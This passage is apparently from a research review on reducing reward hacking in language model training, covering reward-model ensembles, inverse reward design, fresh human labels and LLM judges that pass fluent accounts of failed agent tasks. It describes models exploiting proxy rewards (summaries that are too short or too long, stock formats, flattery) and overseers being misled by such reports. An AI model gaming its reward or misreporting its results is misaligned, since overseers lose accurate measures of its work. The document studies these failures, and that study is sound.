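Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers, the gold score didn't fall with either cautious method, and final quality was up to about 75% better than with a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods alone only reduced the fall, but adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model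 needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and the result was significantly worse.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Those five models shared the same pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. To test whether sharing pretraining matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles with different pretraining worked better than those with shared pretraining, and both worked better than a single model.

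Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to summarise text, its summaries became too short if it was trained for factual accuracy and too long if it was trained for overall quality. Assistants overused stock answer formats. In each case, all the members of the ensemble made the same error, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human comparisons, so their results are probably a better guide to practice than those of Coste and colleagues, who took their labels from a gold model. Researchers also disagree about using the lowest score in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the alternatives, while *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers it as simpler and better suited to the models' uncertainty. How the scores are combined matters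 less than how diverse the models are, because no formula can recover information that is missing from all of them.

A diverse ensemble needs extra memory and computation. For this reason, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *Scalable Ensembling* reduces these demands by having the ensemble's members share one network, with a separate final layer each. But members that share more of the network are likely to share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison that is consistent with this, in which ensembles with small separate additions inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate final layers.

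### Reading the stated reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain conditions in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) introduced a method of the same name that treats the written reward as evidence about what the designers want, instead of as the goal itself.

Suppose designers reward a delivery robot for short routes and test it in a town with no railway. In the next town, the shortest route runs along a railway line. A robot that takes its reward literally will use it. With inverse reward design, the robot's program first works out which true rewards could have led the designers to write this one:

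P(true reward given stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward given true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is how plausible each possible true reward was to begin with. The factor before it is high if the stated reward leads to behaviour in the test town that scores well under that true reward. The test town had no railway, so a true reward with a heavy penalty for using railways explains the designers' choice as well as one with no such penalty. The program therefore remains uncertain about railways and can plan cautiously.

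If the railway route saves 10 points and its hidden penalty is equally likely to be 0, 3 or 15, the average outcome is a gain of 4 and the worst is a loss of 5. A program would take the railway if it chose by the average outcome, but not if it chose by the worst. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to be cautious, such as assuming the worst for each situation separately or assuming it for the journey as a whole. The first is stricter because it can judge each step by a different possible reward.

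*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption, that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment. If the reward already went wrong there and nobody noticed, the program will draw the wrong conclusion. The method also needs a list of possible true rewards, with a starting probability for each. If every reward on the list treats railways as harmless, the program will be wrongly certain that they are. The program can also be too cautious, since a new footbridge is as unfamiliar to it as a railway. The original paper reports that the method reduced side effects and reward hacking, but for a chatbot it would be much harder to list what the designers might have wanted.

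### New labels and verified outcomes

Developers can also correct the proxy during training by asking people to compare the current model's answers and retraining the reward model on their choices. Eisenstein and colleagues' results show why old comparisons become less useful. During reinforcement learning, their reward models' rankings of the answers increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The old comparisons evidently weren't enough to determine which of the new answers were better. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a rule like theirs could indicate when to collect more information about the target, so that developers wouldn't have to do so continuously.

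New labels can reduce random rating errors, but not errors that most raters share. According to Coste and colleagues, human raters typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. If each rater is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right about 90% of the time. But if most raters prefer flattery to a correct answer, adding raters makes a wrong label more likely. OpenAI probably ran into this problem when it used thumbs-up ratings in 2025.

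A program can verify the outcomes of some tasks, such as whether an agent changed a customer's booking. Verifying every attempt may be slow or, in a live system, destructive, so developers often have a second language model read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. These judges tend to accept a fluent account of a task that failed. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used verified outcomes to try to correct this. A program repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions and kept versions that made the judge's verdicts agree better with the known results. The judge then used the final instructions on new records without access to the outcomes.

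On customer-service tasks, the fitted judge passed 11.5% of the failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a judge with general instructions. This is a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as often. The rates are consistent with six wrong passes out of 52 for the fitted judge and nine for the general judge, a difference of only three attempts. If the two judges were equally good, three differences would all favour the same judge one time in four by chance. On a set of online shopping tasks, the fitted judge ranked the results somewhat better, but the general judge's scores were slightly closer to the true ones.

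The idea is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak. The test also did not involve an agent trained to get good ratings from the judge. Such training would push the agent toward whatever the instructions had missed, so developers would have to keep verifying some outcomes and refitting the judge.

### The cost of staying with what is known

A trusted reference is easiest to find for tasks that people already do well. Many developers want systems that do better than any example they have, but a penalty or a quantilizer limits this. If a quantilizer is set to pick actions that a trusted person would choose only once in a million times, the expected hidden harm can be up to a million times that of the person's usual actions, so the developers lose most of the protection.

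Fresh access to the target doesn't have this limitation, because developers can check new behaviour as it appears. But they can check only as fast as they can measure the target, and training can produce new behaviour much faster than people can judge it. Developers would still need to check the model's behaviour even if they fully corrected the proxy. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model would deviate even from a perfect objective, because its data, size and training are all finite.
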